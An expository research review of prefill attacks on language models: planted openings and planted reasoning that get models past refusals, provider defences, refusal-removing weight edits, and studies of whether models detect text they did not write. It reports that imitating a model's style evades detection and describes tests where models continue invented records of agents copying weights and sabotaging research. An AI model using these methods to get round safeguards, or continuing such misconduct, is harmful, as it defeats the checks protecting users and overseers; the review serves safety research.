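Results for Llama 3.1 8B, which both studies tested, help explain why their numbers differ. In Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's smaller study, the model refused more than 93% of requests when there was no attack. In the FAR.AI study, five plain requests were enough to get a harmful reply in 67% of cases. One reason is that Dotsinski and Eustratiadis generated a single reply to each request and always took the likeliest next token, so they missed the occasional lapses that repeated random sampling brings out.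 The two studies also used different requests and judging standards. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used one judge, which counted any reply with information that helped with the request, while FAR.AI required strong, actionable help confirmed by two judges. Because more attempts raise the success rate and stricter judging lowers it, the percentages aren't comparable even for the same model.

Li and colleagues (2025) also tested commercial services. According to Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, they achieved success rates above 99% on several leading models, including closed ones that accepted a supplied opening. Their strongest method used another language model to repeatedly revise the opening and make it more effective. The FAR.AI team got its near-100% results by trying many different openings, which it wrote in advance and never revised. Neither figure is therefore the chance that a single opening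 will work. Li and colleagues' results do show that keeping a model's weights secret doesn't protect it if the service accepts a supplied opening.

### Services that no longer take an opening

A service can block planted openings without retraining its model by always starting the assistant's turn itself, and the main services now do something similar. Brůna and colleagues report that OpenAI's two main text endpoints ignore the supplied opening and generate a fresh reply. Anthropic's newer models return an error instead.

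The *Model Migration Guide* for Claude's API lists that error for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the rule as unchanged from Fable 5. The rule came later to the smallest models. Brůna and colleagues could still plant openings in Claude Haiku 4.5, but Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that the same code can fail on Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026.

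Rejecting openings also breaks harmless software that used them. In *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a June 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, someone using Claude through Google's coding tool Antigravity complained that, by their estimate, more than 70% of their requests were failing with the message "This model does not support assistant message prefill." The tool, not the user, had sent a conversation that ended with an assistant message, and the user couldn't tell whether Google or Anthropic had changed its software.

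The protection is also uneven. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, lists OpenAI, Anthropic (for Claude 4.6) and Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock as blocking supplied openings. But in tests through providers that accepted such openings, both open and closed models were vulnerable. Gaps can remain even within one company, as Gemini 3's two interfaces showed, because each interface to a model needs its own check.

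In 2026, Anthropic introduced *preserved thinking*, a check on the conversation around Claude's encrypted reasoning. It is meant to protect against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Outsiders can't read the encrypted reasoning, but a user could get Claude to decrypt and print it by editing the earlier conversation. Anthropic argues that a model trained on such material may gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against misuse, such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

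Anthropic applies the rule to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It enforces the rule on every account for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. On most of these models, a block of reasoning also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, which makes stolen transcripts less useful.

Preserved thinking is a narrow defence against planted text and doesn't stop anyone from adding to the end of a conversation. Anthropic's documentation explains how to append a turn written by another company's model without invalidating Claude's earlier reasoning. The separate ban on prefills prevents that turn from being an unfinished reply for Claude to complete, but the turn can still be a finished reply that Claude didn't write.

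Legitimate programs have to adapt as well, because many long-running agents shorten old messages to save space or insert reminders partway through, and both now count as changes to the earlier conversation. A developer who deletes a password from the history must also delete every block of reasoning that came after the password first appeared.

### Why downloadable weights are different

All of these measures run on the provider's computers, so they don't protect a model that people run on their own. For example, OpenAI's hosted endpoints ignore a supplied opening, but anyone can download its GPT-OSS models and write whatever they like at the start of a reply. In the FAR.AI study, the best single strategy succeeded on 90.5% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B when an empty reasoning channel preceded the planted opening.

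Filters are just as easy to leave out, so Dotsinski and Eustratiadis conclude that a defence for open-weight models has to be in the trained parameters. A developer who builds a better defence into the next release still cannot recall copies of the last one.

One might object that even this is pointless, since anyone with the weights can alter them. A common method, *abliteration*, edits a model's parameters to suppress refusals, and people share the edited models online. Struppek and colleagues compared planted openings with three such models. They gave each model every ClearHarm request five times, with no planted opening. The edited GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful answers to 98.3% of requests, Qwen3-Next Instruct to 91.6% and Qwen3-Next Thinking to 78.2%.

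They describe the edited models' results as roughly equal to the original models' results of 100%, 97.2% and 75.4%, which count a request as a success if any opening worked. But the openings result allowed 115 attempts at each request, while the edited models had five. The best single opening strategy, also with five attempts, reached 90.5%, 87.2% and 32.4%. With equal attempts, removing the refusals worked better on all three models, and by a very wide margin on the third, which resisted openings most.

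Whether planted openings or editing the model produced better answers depended on the model. Struppek and colleagues took the most helpful reply from each method and had GPT-5.2 compare them for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the reply from planted openings higher in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, but the edited model's reply higher in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The best reply from planted openings was chosen from more attempts, which makes their win on GPT-OSS less impressive and their losses on the Qwen models more so. Editing can also damage a model's general abilities, which might explain part of the GPT-OSS result.

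The objection therefore holds for a determined attacker with a good computer. Even if a model overrode every planted opening, an attacker could still edit its weights or download a copy that someone else has edited. But planting an opening is easier, because it takes a few lines of code and doesn't change the model. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, where they may be able to supply an opening but can't change the weights. Hosts can block openings at the interface, but some in Do's tests didn't. If a host doesn't block them, a model that had learned to recover from a bad opening would still offer protection.

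## Planted reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers has more room to override planted text, because it has hundreds or thousands of tokens in which to detect a dangerous request or a mistake in an earlier step. But it generates its reasoning one token at a time, just as it does its answer, so an attacker who can plant text in the reply can often plant it in the reasoning too.

In the token sequence, the channel is an ordinary stretch of text between two markers. The model generates reasoning $r$, closes the channel and generates an answer $a$:

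$$p(r, a \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

The second factor is the reason for having the channel, since a correct intermediate result in $r$ makes a correct answer more likely. If someone replaces the reasoning with planted text $\hat{r}$ and closes the channel, the first factor drops out and the answer comes from $p(a \mid x, \hat{r})$. If they leave the channel open, the model first adds some reasoning of its own, $r'$:

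$$p(r', a \mid x, \hat{r}) = p(r' \mid x, \hat{r})\, p(a \mid x, \hat{r}, r')$$

Suppose someone plants "The user wants the ending, so I'll go through the last scene" in the reasoning of the film club's chatbot. If the reasoning channel is still open, the chatbot can add "Wait, I'm not supposed to give endings away" before it answers. If the channel is closed, the chatbot can only change course in the answer itself, starting with the first word.

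### Planted reasoning with and without an opening

Brůna and colleagues tested planted reasoning separately from planted openings. They used no opening, a general agreement to help, or an agreement that named the topic, each with and without planted reasoning. They ran 100 AdvBench requests through all six conditions on three models. For the planted reasoning, Wizard-Vicuna-30B, an old chat model without safeguards, wrote a harmful first-person plan for each request. To discourage the target model from reasoning further, the researchers ended every plan with the same sentence announcing that the answer was about to begin.

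DeepSeek's interface lets customers fill in a field for earlier reasoning, so the researchers put the plan in DeepSeek V4 Flash's actual reasoning channel. Google and Anthropic offer no such field, so for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5 the researchers put the plan at the start of the visible reply, between markers that made it look like reasoning. For those two models, the experiment tested an unusually long prefill rather than the reasoning channel.

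The table gives the share of requests that produced a full hit.

| Model | Planted reasoning | No opening | General agreement | Agreement naming the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | No | 1% | 78% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Yes | 1% | 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 0% | 19% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | 0% | 65% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 0% | 1% | 1% |
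| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Planted reasoning had no effect by itself. A model could have a complete harmful plan in its context, apparently in its own words, and still refuse. But adding the plan made planted openings much more effective on the two vulnerable models. The largest gain was on DeepSeek, where the success rate of a general agreement rose from 19% to 65%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly responded to any of the planted reasoning. It gave a partial hit on at most 8% of requests, when the plan came with a general agreement. Brůna and colleagues note that Anthropic lists susceptibility to prefills among the things it evaluates, and that the resistance would also fit with a growing ability in Claude models to notice altered text, which the next section discusses. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

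The researchers expected a model with visible reasoning to resist ordinary openings better, because it could recover while thinking. DeepSeek did resist them better than Gemini. With a general agreement and no planted reasoning, it also gave partial hits on 22% of requests, so it often started a harmful answer and then stopped. The researchers call these results partial support for their expectation. I would give them less weight without the other evidence below, because two models from different companies differ in far more than whether their reasoning is visible, and Google's safety filter was off by default.

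The test was also small, with one set of requests and one automatic judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash itself. One of the researchers rescored a DeepSeek condition by hand and agreed with the judge in 92% of cases.

### Finished and unfinished sentences

A plan achieves nothing alone but helps a lot once an opening follows it. To explain this, Brůna and colleagues point to where the planted text stops. Their plans end with a finished sentence, after which many next words are plausible, including the first words of a refusal. Their openings break off before the promised material, which leaves few natural continuations other than the material itself. In the film club's case, "Sorry" can follow "Let's begin." but doesn't fit after "Sure, here is the ending: in the last scene, the", which needs a noun.

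This *boundary account* is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. Brůna and colleagues didn't measure next-token probabilities, and they leave the question to future work. Besides changing the punctuation, adding an opening put words of agreement into the context and moved the model from planning an answer to giving one. A cleaner test would cut the same plan off mid-sentence, or end the opening with a full stop, and see whether the success rates reverse.

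The indirect evidence is mixed. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, found that models are less certain of the next token at paragraph breaks than elsewhere, as the account requires. But on DeepSeek, the opening that named the topic worked better than the general one, even though it could almost stand as a complete sentence and the general one clearly could not. An opening's effect therefore seems to depend on what it commits the model to as well as where it stops.

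### Harmful reasoning before a refusal

The FAR.AI study of open-weight models seems to contradict the finding that planted reasoning has no effect. Struppek and colleagues planted openings at the start of the reasoning channel and left the channel open. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models often wrote the harmful material there, then closed the channel and refused in the answer.

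The researchers counted these replies as successful attacks. The material was usually well organised, often as numbered steps or working code, and someone running the model on their own computer can read all of it. This is a late override, though it would look like a plain refusal on a service that hides the reasoning. Much of the apparent contradiction between studies therefore arises because researchers planted different text and checked different parts of the output for harm. Reinforcement learning on unsafe reasoning, discussed under backing out during generation, is one response to harmful material in the reasoning.

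OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B behaved differently, giving a harmful reply to only 25% of requests when openings were planted in its reasoning, even with all 115 openings. It typically wrote a short explanation of why the request was not allowed and then refused. When the reasoning channel was empty and the opening was in the answer, as in the earlier results, it gave a harmful reply to at least 99% of requests. This is the best evidence that reasoning can help a model override a planted opening, although the opening's location also changed between the two tests.

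Skipping the reasoning lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on a set of hard mathematics problems from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. This may not matter to an attacker whose question needs recall more than calculation. However, attackers cannot always skip the reasoning, since recent Qwen3 models mostly reasoned anyway when a planted marker closed the reasoning channel.

The protection was also weaker against text written for a particular model. Struppek and colleagues imitated the way GPT-OSS-120B normally assesses a request, and harmful replies rose to 92.2%, while mathematics performance fell by only 4.8 points. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, a similar imitation reached 54.8%, compared with 32.4% for the best general strategy. The rate was 83.8% when they also cut the reasoning short. Brůna and colleagues' plans came from a much older model and probably read quite unlike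 the targets' own reasoning. Models may more easily abandon such *off-policy text*, meaning text they would have been unlikely to produce themselves, so the near-zero result doesn't establish a general rule about planted reasoning.

### Recovering from mistakes in mathematics

Mathematics is a cleaner test of recovery because answers are either right or wrong and safety training doesn't push the model to refuse. Jeon and colleagues took failed solutions by Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to problems from AIME 2026, an American competition for school students. They cut each solution at ten evenly spaced points and had the model continue the text before each cut 16 times. In the solutions they show, continuations from early cuts often reached the right answer. At some point the success rate dropped sharply, and continuations from later cuts rarely recovered.

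Part of the drop may have come from the length limit, which covered both the retained text and the continuation, so a late cut also left the model less room to finish. Still, other work on natural errors fits the pattern. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that mistakes in a 1.5-billion-parameter model often arise early and then spread through steps that each follow sensibly from the one before.

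Jeon and colleagues next tried to redirect the failed solutions. Inserting "Wait" or an explicit instruction to try another method into the model's own text made almost no difference. The same words worked much better as a new message from the user. They built a system that picks out likely failures, chooses where to cut them off and inserts a short user message asking for a concise solution. Across four models and six sets of problems, it raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3%. Some of this gain probably came from finishing within the length limit, because doubling the limit shrank the system's lead over the best rival method from 16.2 points to 4.9.

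### The self-correction blind spot

Who appears to have written a mistake also matters when the mistake itself stays the same. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The *self-correction blind spot* compares the two rates:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

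A value of 0 means that the model corrects both equally well, and 1 means that it never corrects the error in its own turn. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial sums to real mistakes in long solutions. In one example, the planted reply gives 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, and the model ends its turn. The planted sentence was complete, so a sentence boundary is evidently not enough for an override, and the model also needs some tendency to write a correction there.

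Tsui attributes the missing tendency to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets examined, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large collections of reasoning, the medians were 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning cut its blind spot by 76.0%. On school mathematics problems, the trained model recovered from 36.3% of errors in its own turn and 55.6% of those in the user's. Its blind spot on these problems was 0.347, down from 0.971 before training. Models built for reasoning had small, sometimes negative, blind spots.

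Experiments on the internal activity of two small models support the idea that the speaker's role matters. Tsui calculated the average difference in activity between when an error appeared in the model's turn and when the same error appeared in the user's. Shifting the activity towards the user's side made the models correct more of their own errors. But this doesn't fully explain the blind spot, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) still treats its cause as an open theoretical question.

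The 64.5% also doesn't estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in normal use. Tsui collected errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

Adding "Wait" after the planted error cut the blind spot by 89.3% in Tsui's tests but did little in those of Jeon and colleagues. This is probably because Tsui's models rarely wrote such words unprompted, while reasoning models already write them often. Another "Wait" adds little if the model rechecks a detail and then returns to the same mistaken approach.

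### Why studies of reasoning models disagree

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models recover poorly from planted thoughts, even though their small blind spots suggest they should recover well. They began the reasoning of five smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with one of four kinds of text: empty rambling, work on an unrelated question, work on a slightly altered question, or a wrong solution. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value. Yet when asked directly, the larger models identified the unrelated thoughts almost perfectly.

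The researchers read 30 failures by the largest model (70 billion parameters) after a short unrelated thought was planted in its reasoning. In 28, the model kept working on the wrong question. In 29, it stopped to reconsider at least once, but only to check a step in the reasoning it was already following. Adding a sentence that told the model to think again helped most when the planted text was a wrong solution or an altered question, but even then accuracy reached at most about half its usual level.

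Larger models did worse than smaller ones after short, unrelated thoughts were planted in their reasoning, and the same pattern appeared in a safety test. Yang and colleagues asked models a harmless question but planted a harmful one in their reasoning, with text urging them to answer it. The smallest model in each of three families resisted best. When the attack was in the user's message instead, the larger DeepSeek models resisted better, so resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence of resistance to the other.

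Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) reported much more encouraging results in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They interrupted nine models' own correct solutions at five points and made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, a false fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. They generated eight continuations and counted a model as robust on a problem if most were correct. Robustness was nearly perfect in most cases, and larger models generally did better.

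Recovering from an inserted Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning by more than 50% in every model. In mathematics, the most damaging change was a faithful paraphrase of the model's own work. About 15% of sentences normally expressed doubt, but only about 8% did after a paraphrase. The models seem to have continued in the more confident style, and they often stopped too soon.

The two studies differ in how much sound reasoning the model had to return to. Yang and colleagues replaced the whole beginning, while von Recum and colleagues usually changed one step and kept the model's earlier work. The changes in the von Recum study did more harm when they came early. This is compatible with Jeon and colleagues' finding that early cuts gave better results. Cutting a failed solution early removes most of the bad text, while interrupting a good solution early leaves little good text before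 the interruption.

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) varied the position of the interruption within one experiment. They interrupted 15 models with a stretch of the same model's reasoning about a different question, a fifth as long as the full reasoning it came from. On questions that every model could reliably solve, average recovery was 74.9% in mathematics and 59.1% in coding. Interruptions at the start reduced recovery the most, even though models usually spend their first paragraph restating the question. When Li and Goyal kept that paragraph, recovery averaged more than 83.5% for all but two models.

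Recovery rates also depend on the choice of questions. Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time on the shared questions, but 74.6% on a sample of all the questions it could solve, which would include harder ones. Von Recum and colleagues also used only problems that all their models had solved, including one with 1.5 billion parameters, so their near-perfect scores probably overstate how well the larger models recover.

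Skill at mathematics didn't predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the best ordinary score of the 15 models but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Li and Goyal then trained small models on correct solutions from AM-Thinking-32B and from two models that recovered better. The small models reached similar ordinary scores, but those trained on AM-Thinking-32B's solutions recovered less often, even though all the training solutions were correct. Reinforcement learning closed the gap. Li and Goyal suggest this is because it exposes a model to its own failed attempts and rewards it for recovering from them, while correct examples show only what good reasoning looks like.

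## Forged earlier turns and recognising text one did not write

A model might abandon planted text because of the text's content, or because it recognises that the text isn't its own. The difference matters to attackers, who could avoid recognition by imitating the model's style, and to safety researchers, whose tests often assume that a model treats planted text as its own. Harmful requests are a poor way to distinguish the two explanations. A model that won't finish a planted opening to a poison recipe may be refusing to write about poison, as it would if the same words were in the user's message.

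Wang and colleagues therefore asked about trivial choices, such as whether to drink from a ceramic mug or a glass tumbler. GPT-5 wrote the questions, with instructions to avoid politics, ethics and AI safety, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They put each question to a model in seven wordings and kept it only if the model chose the same option every time, which left between 346 and 673 questions for each of eight models. Safety rules don't forbid praising glass tumblers, so a model that abandons such praise is not making a safety refusal.

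The researchers planted text at the start of the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an earlier turn. The text planted in the reasoning or the answer broke off mid-sentence. The forged earlier turn was complete, and the user then asked for one final answer, so the model began a new message instead of finishing a planted sentence. After each reply, the researchers asked the model whether it had written all of its earlier content. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

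### What the detection scores mean

To allow for models that disown too much, Wang and colleagues averaged the success rates on planted and genuine text:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(P(\text{“not me”} \mid \text{planted}) + P(\text{“me”} \mid \text{genuine})\Big)$$

The score averages accuracy on planted and genuine text, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned about 35% of planted reasoning that opposed its preference and none of its genuine text. It therefore scored $(0.35 + 1.00)/2$, or about 67.5%, even though it missed about two thirds of the planted reasoning.

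In a comparison of different questions, allowing the model to reason before answering also raised its balanced accuracy on planted reasoning from 72% to 96%. Its scores were lower when the question did not mention that a prefill attack was possible. Among other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied writing 89% of planted reasoning even when it answered without reasoning first, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three open-weight models almost never denied writing anything.

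In the main test, the target model had itself written the planted text, in a separate session where it was instructed to argue for the other option. The words Opus 4.5 disowned as "not my own" were therefore ones it had written, but would not have chosen in that conversation.

### Detection without override, and override without detection

Across all models, kinds of planting and directions of argument, the correlation between balanced accuracy at detecting planted text and the rate of overriding it was only 0.08. It should be higher if models overrode planted text because they recognised it. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 detected planted text without overriding it, or overrode it without detecting it, when the text opposed its preference.

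| Where the text was planted | Detected | Detected but deferred | Overrode without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Adding the last two columns gives a mismatch in 32% to 40% of trials. When the planted text was the start of its answer, Opus 4.5 disowned it in only 35% of trials, and in about four fifths of those it had continued the text anyway. After a forged turn, the more common mismatch was the reverse, in which Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference but claimed to have written both answers. Similarly, the larger reasoning models in Yang and colleagues' study could identify an unrelated thought when asked but still followed it.

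The correlation of 0.08 compares models and settings, so recognition and overriding can still be linked within a single setting. For planted reasoning, the table implies that out of every 100 texts, Opus 4.5 overrode about 24 of the 35 it disowned and only 25 of the other 65. This does not establish that recognition helps, because the model was asked about authorship after it replied, and an override could itself have revealed that the text was planted. In one trial, the planted reasoning leaned towards a saltwater aquarium and the model then answered "Freshwater". When asked to explain its verdict on authorship, it pointed to the contradiction that its own answer had created. It cited a contradiction of this sort in half of the forged turns that it detected.

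### Style and preference

Wang and colleagues next varied the wording of the planted text and the position it argued for separately. They had other models rephrase the text without changing its argument. Rephrasing multiplied Opus 4.5's odds of detecting the planted text by 4.7, which would raise a 10% chance to about 34%. The effect was larger for Claude Haiku 4.5 and absent for Gemini 3 Flash. After the researchers allowed for the text's position, another model's wording made essentially no difference to whether the models overrode it.

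In the reverse test, they showed the writer five of the target's own answers to imitate. Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% for the three kinds of planting to 6%, 0% and 0%. Overrides also became less common, but the drop was smaller. An attacker who copies a model's style can therefore largely avoid detection without removing the model's tendency to return to its own view.

Some models that seemed unable to detect planted text could do so when its style was more conspicuous. Gemma 3 27B flagged as not its own 1% of planted texts in capital letters and exclamation marks, 33% in pirate dialect, and 96% in a babyish internet style full of stuttering and invented words. DeepSeek V3 flagged none in the first two styles and 7.5% in the third.

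Position had much more effect on overriding. The odds of an override were between 6.5 and 32 times higher when the text opposed the model's preference than when it agreed. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers counted an override whenever the final answer departed from the planted position. When the planted text argued for what the model preferred, an override meant abandoning that preference, which there is little reason to expect. A better test used questions on which Opus 4.5 had been less consistent to begin with. The more consistently it had held a preference, the more often it overrode text opposing it, while detection stayed about the same.

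Brůna and colleagues thought Claude Haiku 4.5 might resist planted reasoning partly because it recognises that it did not write it. These results count against that suggestion. Foreign wording raised the odds that Haiku would disown an opposing text at least fifteenfold but barely changed the odds that it would override one. If recognition led to resistance, the odds of overriding should have risen too. The questions here were harmless, so this is only indirect evidence about dangerous requests.

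The split is wider on more serious questions. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 331 items about ethics and about goals such as gaining power. Opus 4.5 overrode 87% of planted reasoning, up from 49%, but its balanced accuracy in recognising it fell from 67% to 53%, close to chance. In one trial, the forged turn contained the verdict that it was immoral to wake a niece for school because she needed her sleep. The model reversed the verdict but treated the absurdity as its own mistake, writing that its "first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree". It would have been wrong to take this reversal as a sign of recognition, which is the error the harmless questions were meant to prevent.

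Recognition could still be one cause among several. When a system prompt warned Opus 4.5 that some of its content might be planted, overrides rose by 17 to 45 percentage points and detection by 24 to 28. However, the warning included an instruction to refuse to be steered by content that wasn't the model's own, so the extra overrides could have come from that instruction rather than from better recognition. The warning also increased false overrides. When the earlier turn was genuine, the model changed its answer in 12% of replies, up from 1% without the warning.

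### What the model compares the text with

To recognise that a planted word is not its own, a model needs some idea of what it would have written instead. It could work this out afterwards from the conversation, or it could use what its network had already computed before the planted word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) presents a way to distinguish between these two possibilities.

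Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but planted a random word, such as "bread", as the reply. In the next turn, the user asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but while the model processed the original sentence, before the planted word, he added the pattern of internal activity that normally appears when the model is about to talk about bread. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it.

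Two controls, each run on Opus 4.1, make this more convincing. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word showed that the effect depended on the match with the planted word and not just on disturbing the model. Adding the right pattern after the planted word, while the model processed the user's question, had no similar effect. A model that only recomputed its answer from the visible words should have kept disowning "bread", so the answer must depend partly on an internal trace of what the model was about to write. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many other Claude models.

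G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found the same dependence in an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food and planted the words "Haggis is" at the start of the answer. When asked afterwards, the model usually said that someone had planted the opening. A language model stores intermediate results for each token it reads and uses them, through attention, when it processes later tokens. The researchers replaced the stored results for the user's message with those from a different request, "Describe haggis". The text stayed the same, but the stored plan now matched the answer.

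Across five subjects, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the replacement. Afterwards it fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth. The opposite swap made the model label its own answer as prefilled, and this worked at some point in the reply for all eight subjects tested. It worked even when the researchers made the swap after the model had finished answering. The model therefore seems to compare its plan with its answer when asked for a verdict, which would help explain why models so seldom mention prefills unprompted.

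There is also a quieter kind of recognition that needs no question. G. and Lindsey measured the uncertainty of a model's next-token predictions by their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one of the two has a 99% probability. Five chat models from different developers read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each was more certain of the next token in its own answers than in any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and clearest at about 70 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B didn't show it. Planted openings on an unexpected subject, such as haggis, also made the chat model less certain over the rest of its reply.

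The model's stated verdict doesn't appear to draw on this uncertainty. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the swap that affected the network's representations of surprise and uncertainty, the verdict didn't change. The rest of the swap reproduced the whole effect. A model can thus react in its predictions to text it didn't write without being able to report it. G. and Lindsey suggest using the internal signal to defend against planted openings, but they didn't test such a defence.

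Studies that alter a model's internal activity instead of planting text suggest a similar gap. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model denied that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier context, although signs of the injection were clear inside the network and faded only in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with 0.6% more false alarms. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could tell that something was wrong but could not reliably name the injected concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

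### Altered reasoning mostly passes unnoticed

Reasoning models have a long record of their own work to check, which might help them detect tampering. Cywiński and colleagues tested this informally in *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering* (2025) by editing the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on mathematics problems. The models rarely flagged the edits, according to a summary in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026). They were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

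Napa and colleagues followed this up with four open models and a wider range of edits. Even when warned that someone might have altered the reasoning, the models were generally only a little more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing. On two of the three sets of questions, most results were no better than chance when the researchers had deleted the entire second half of the reasoning. Without a warning, the models were at chance. They spotted changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own, so any skill they had came from noticing oddities in general and not from knowing their own style.

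When told that someone had inserted one step that had nothing to do with the problem, the models located it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. They located a paraphrased or deleted step at rates in the low single digits. Recognition is therefore an unlikely explanation for the near-perfect recovery that von Recum and colleagues saw after changing a single step in a model's reasoning. The models they tested probably recovered by checking the mathematics.

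Unlike the models in these studies, most leading commercial models don't accept planted reasoning, and Napa and colleagues suspect they would do better. Wang and colleagues' results for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 make that plausible, but those tests put the "reasoning" in the visible reply. In 97% of its explanations for disowning planted reasoning, Opus 4.5 mentioned an unusual structure, mainly the visible thinking tags. The structure can't be the full explanation, since the model's genuine replies in this test could contain the same tags, but it leaves some doubt about how well the result applies to a real reasoning channel.

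A model that does notice a discrepancy may also draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes models with an injected belief about what the user had asked for. The models assumed that the user had changed their mind, rather than suspecting tampering. A warning made them discuss the conflict in their reasoning, so they appeared vigilant to anyone reading it, but they still went ahead with the wrong task.

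### Detection is rarely volunteered

Most detection rates so far come from asking models directly. To see what models do unprompted, Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from public datasets, replaced one assistant turn in most copies and gave the copies to 14 models. When the researchers asked the models to rate how likely it was that someone had replaced the turn, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, giving a replaced turn a higher rating than an untouched one about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models did worse than guessing.

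When the user only asked for help to continue, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of replies. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the planted turn was an apology for knowing nothing about LangChain, a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the chance of tampering at 100 out of 100 when asked, but when it was just continuing the conversation, it responded sensibly to the user's distress and didn't mention the apology.

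None of the tested models had written the original turns either, so this experiment measured whether a model could notice a change of author within a conversation. This is easier to compare across models, but it isn't the same as a model recognising its own writing.

### Handing a model misconduct to continue

A model's recognition of text it did not write becomes a practical problem when safety researchers plant misconduct in *misalignment-continuation tests*. They use these tests because a model may start misbehaving too rarely for anyone to catch it. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran one with 500 invented records of AI agents at work. In the records, the agents copied their own weights out of a company, sabotaged research or opened data without permission. One model wrote the records, and another sent them back for revision until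 they looked realistic. The researchers cut each record shortly before a late act of misconduct and let the tested model take the next step.

Newer models mostly declined to continue the misconduct. GPT-5.2 avoided it in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Release date predicted the results better than model size, and Haiku 4.5 beat the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored about 76%. Models acknowledged the earlier misconduct less often. Opus 4.5 did so in about 48% of its replies, and most models did so in fewer than 10%. Wang and colleagues note that Robert Kirk and colleagues later built a similar test of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

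The improvement could mean that newer models are more inclined to return to good behaviour, which is what the test is supposed to measure. They could also be better at seeing that the earlier actions were wrong, at recognising that they are being tested, or at telling that the actions weren't theirs. Wang and colleagues examined the last possibility by asking each model, after it had replied, whether it had produced the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 denied producing them in 88% of the records.

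That figure has no control for false alarms. A control would need records of serious misconduct by Opus 4.5 itself, which are hard to find. The model may have disowned the records because it rejected the behaviour. Such answers can be very misleading. On ordinary programming tasks, its successor, Opus 4.6, disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work.

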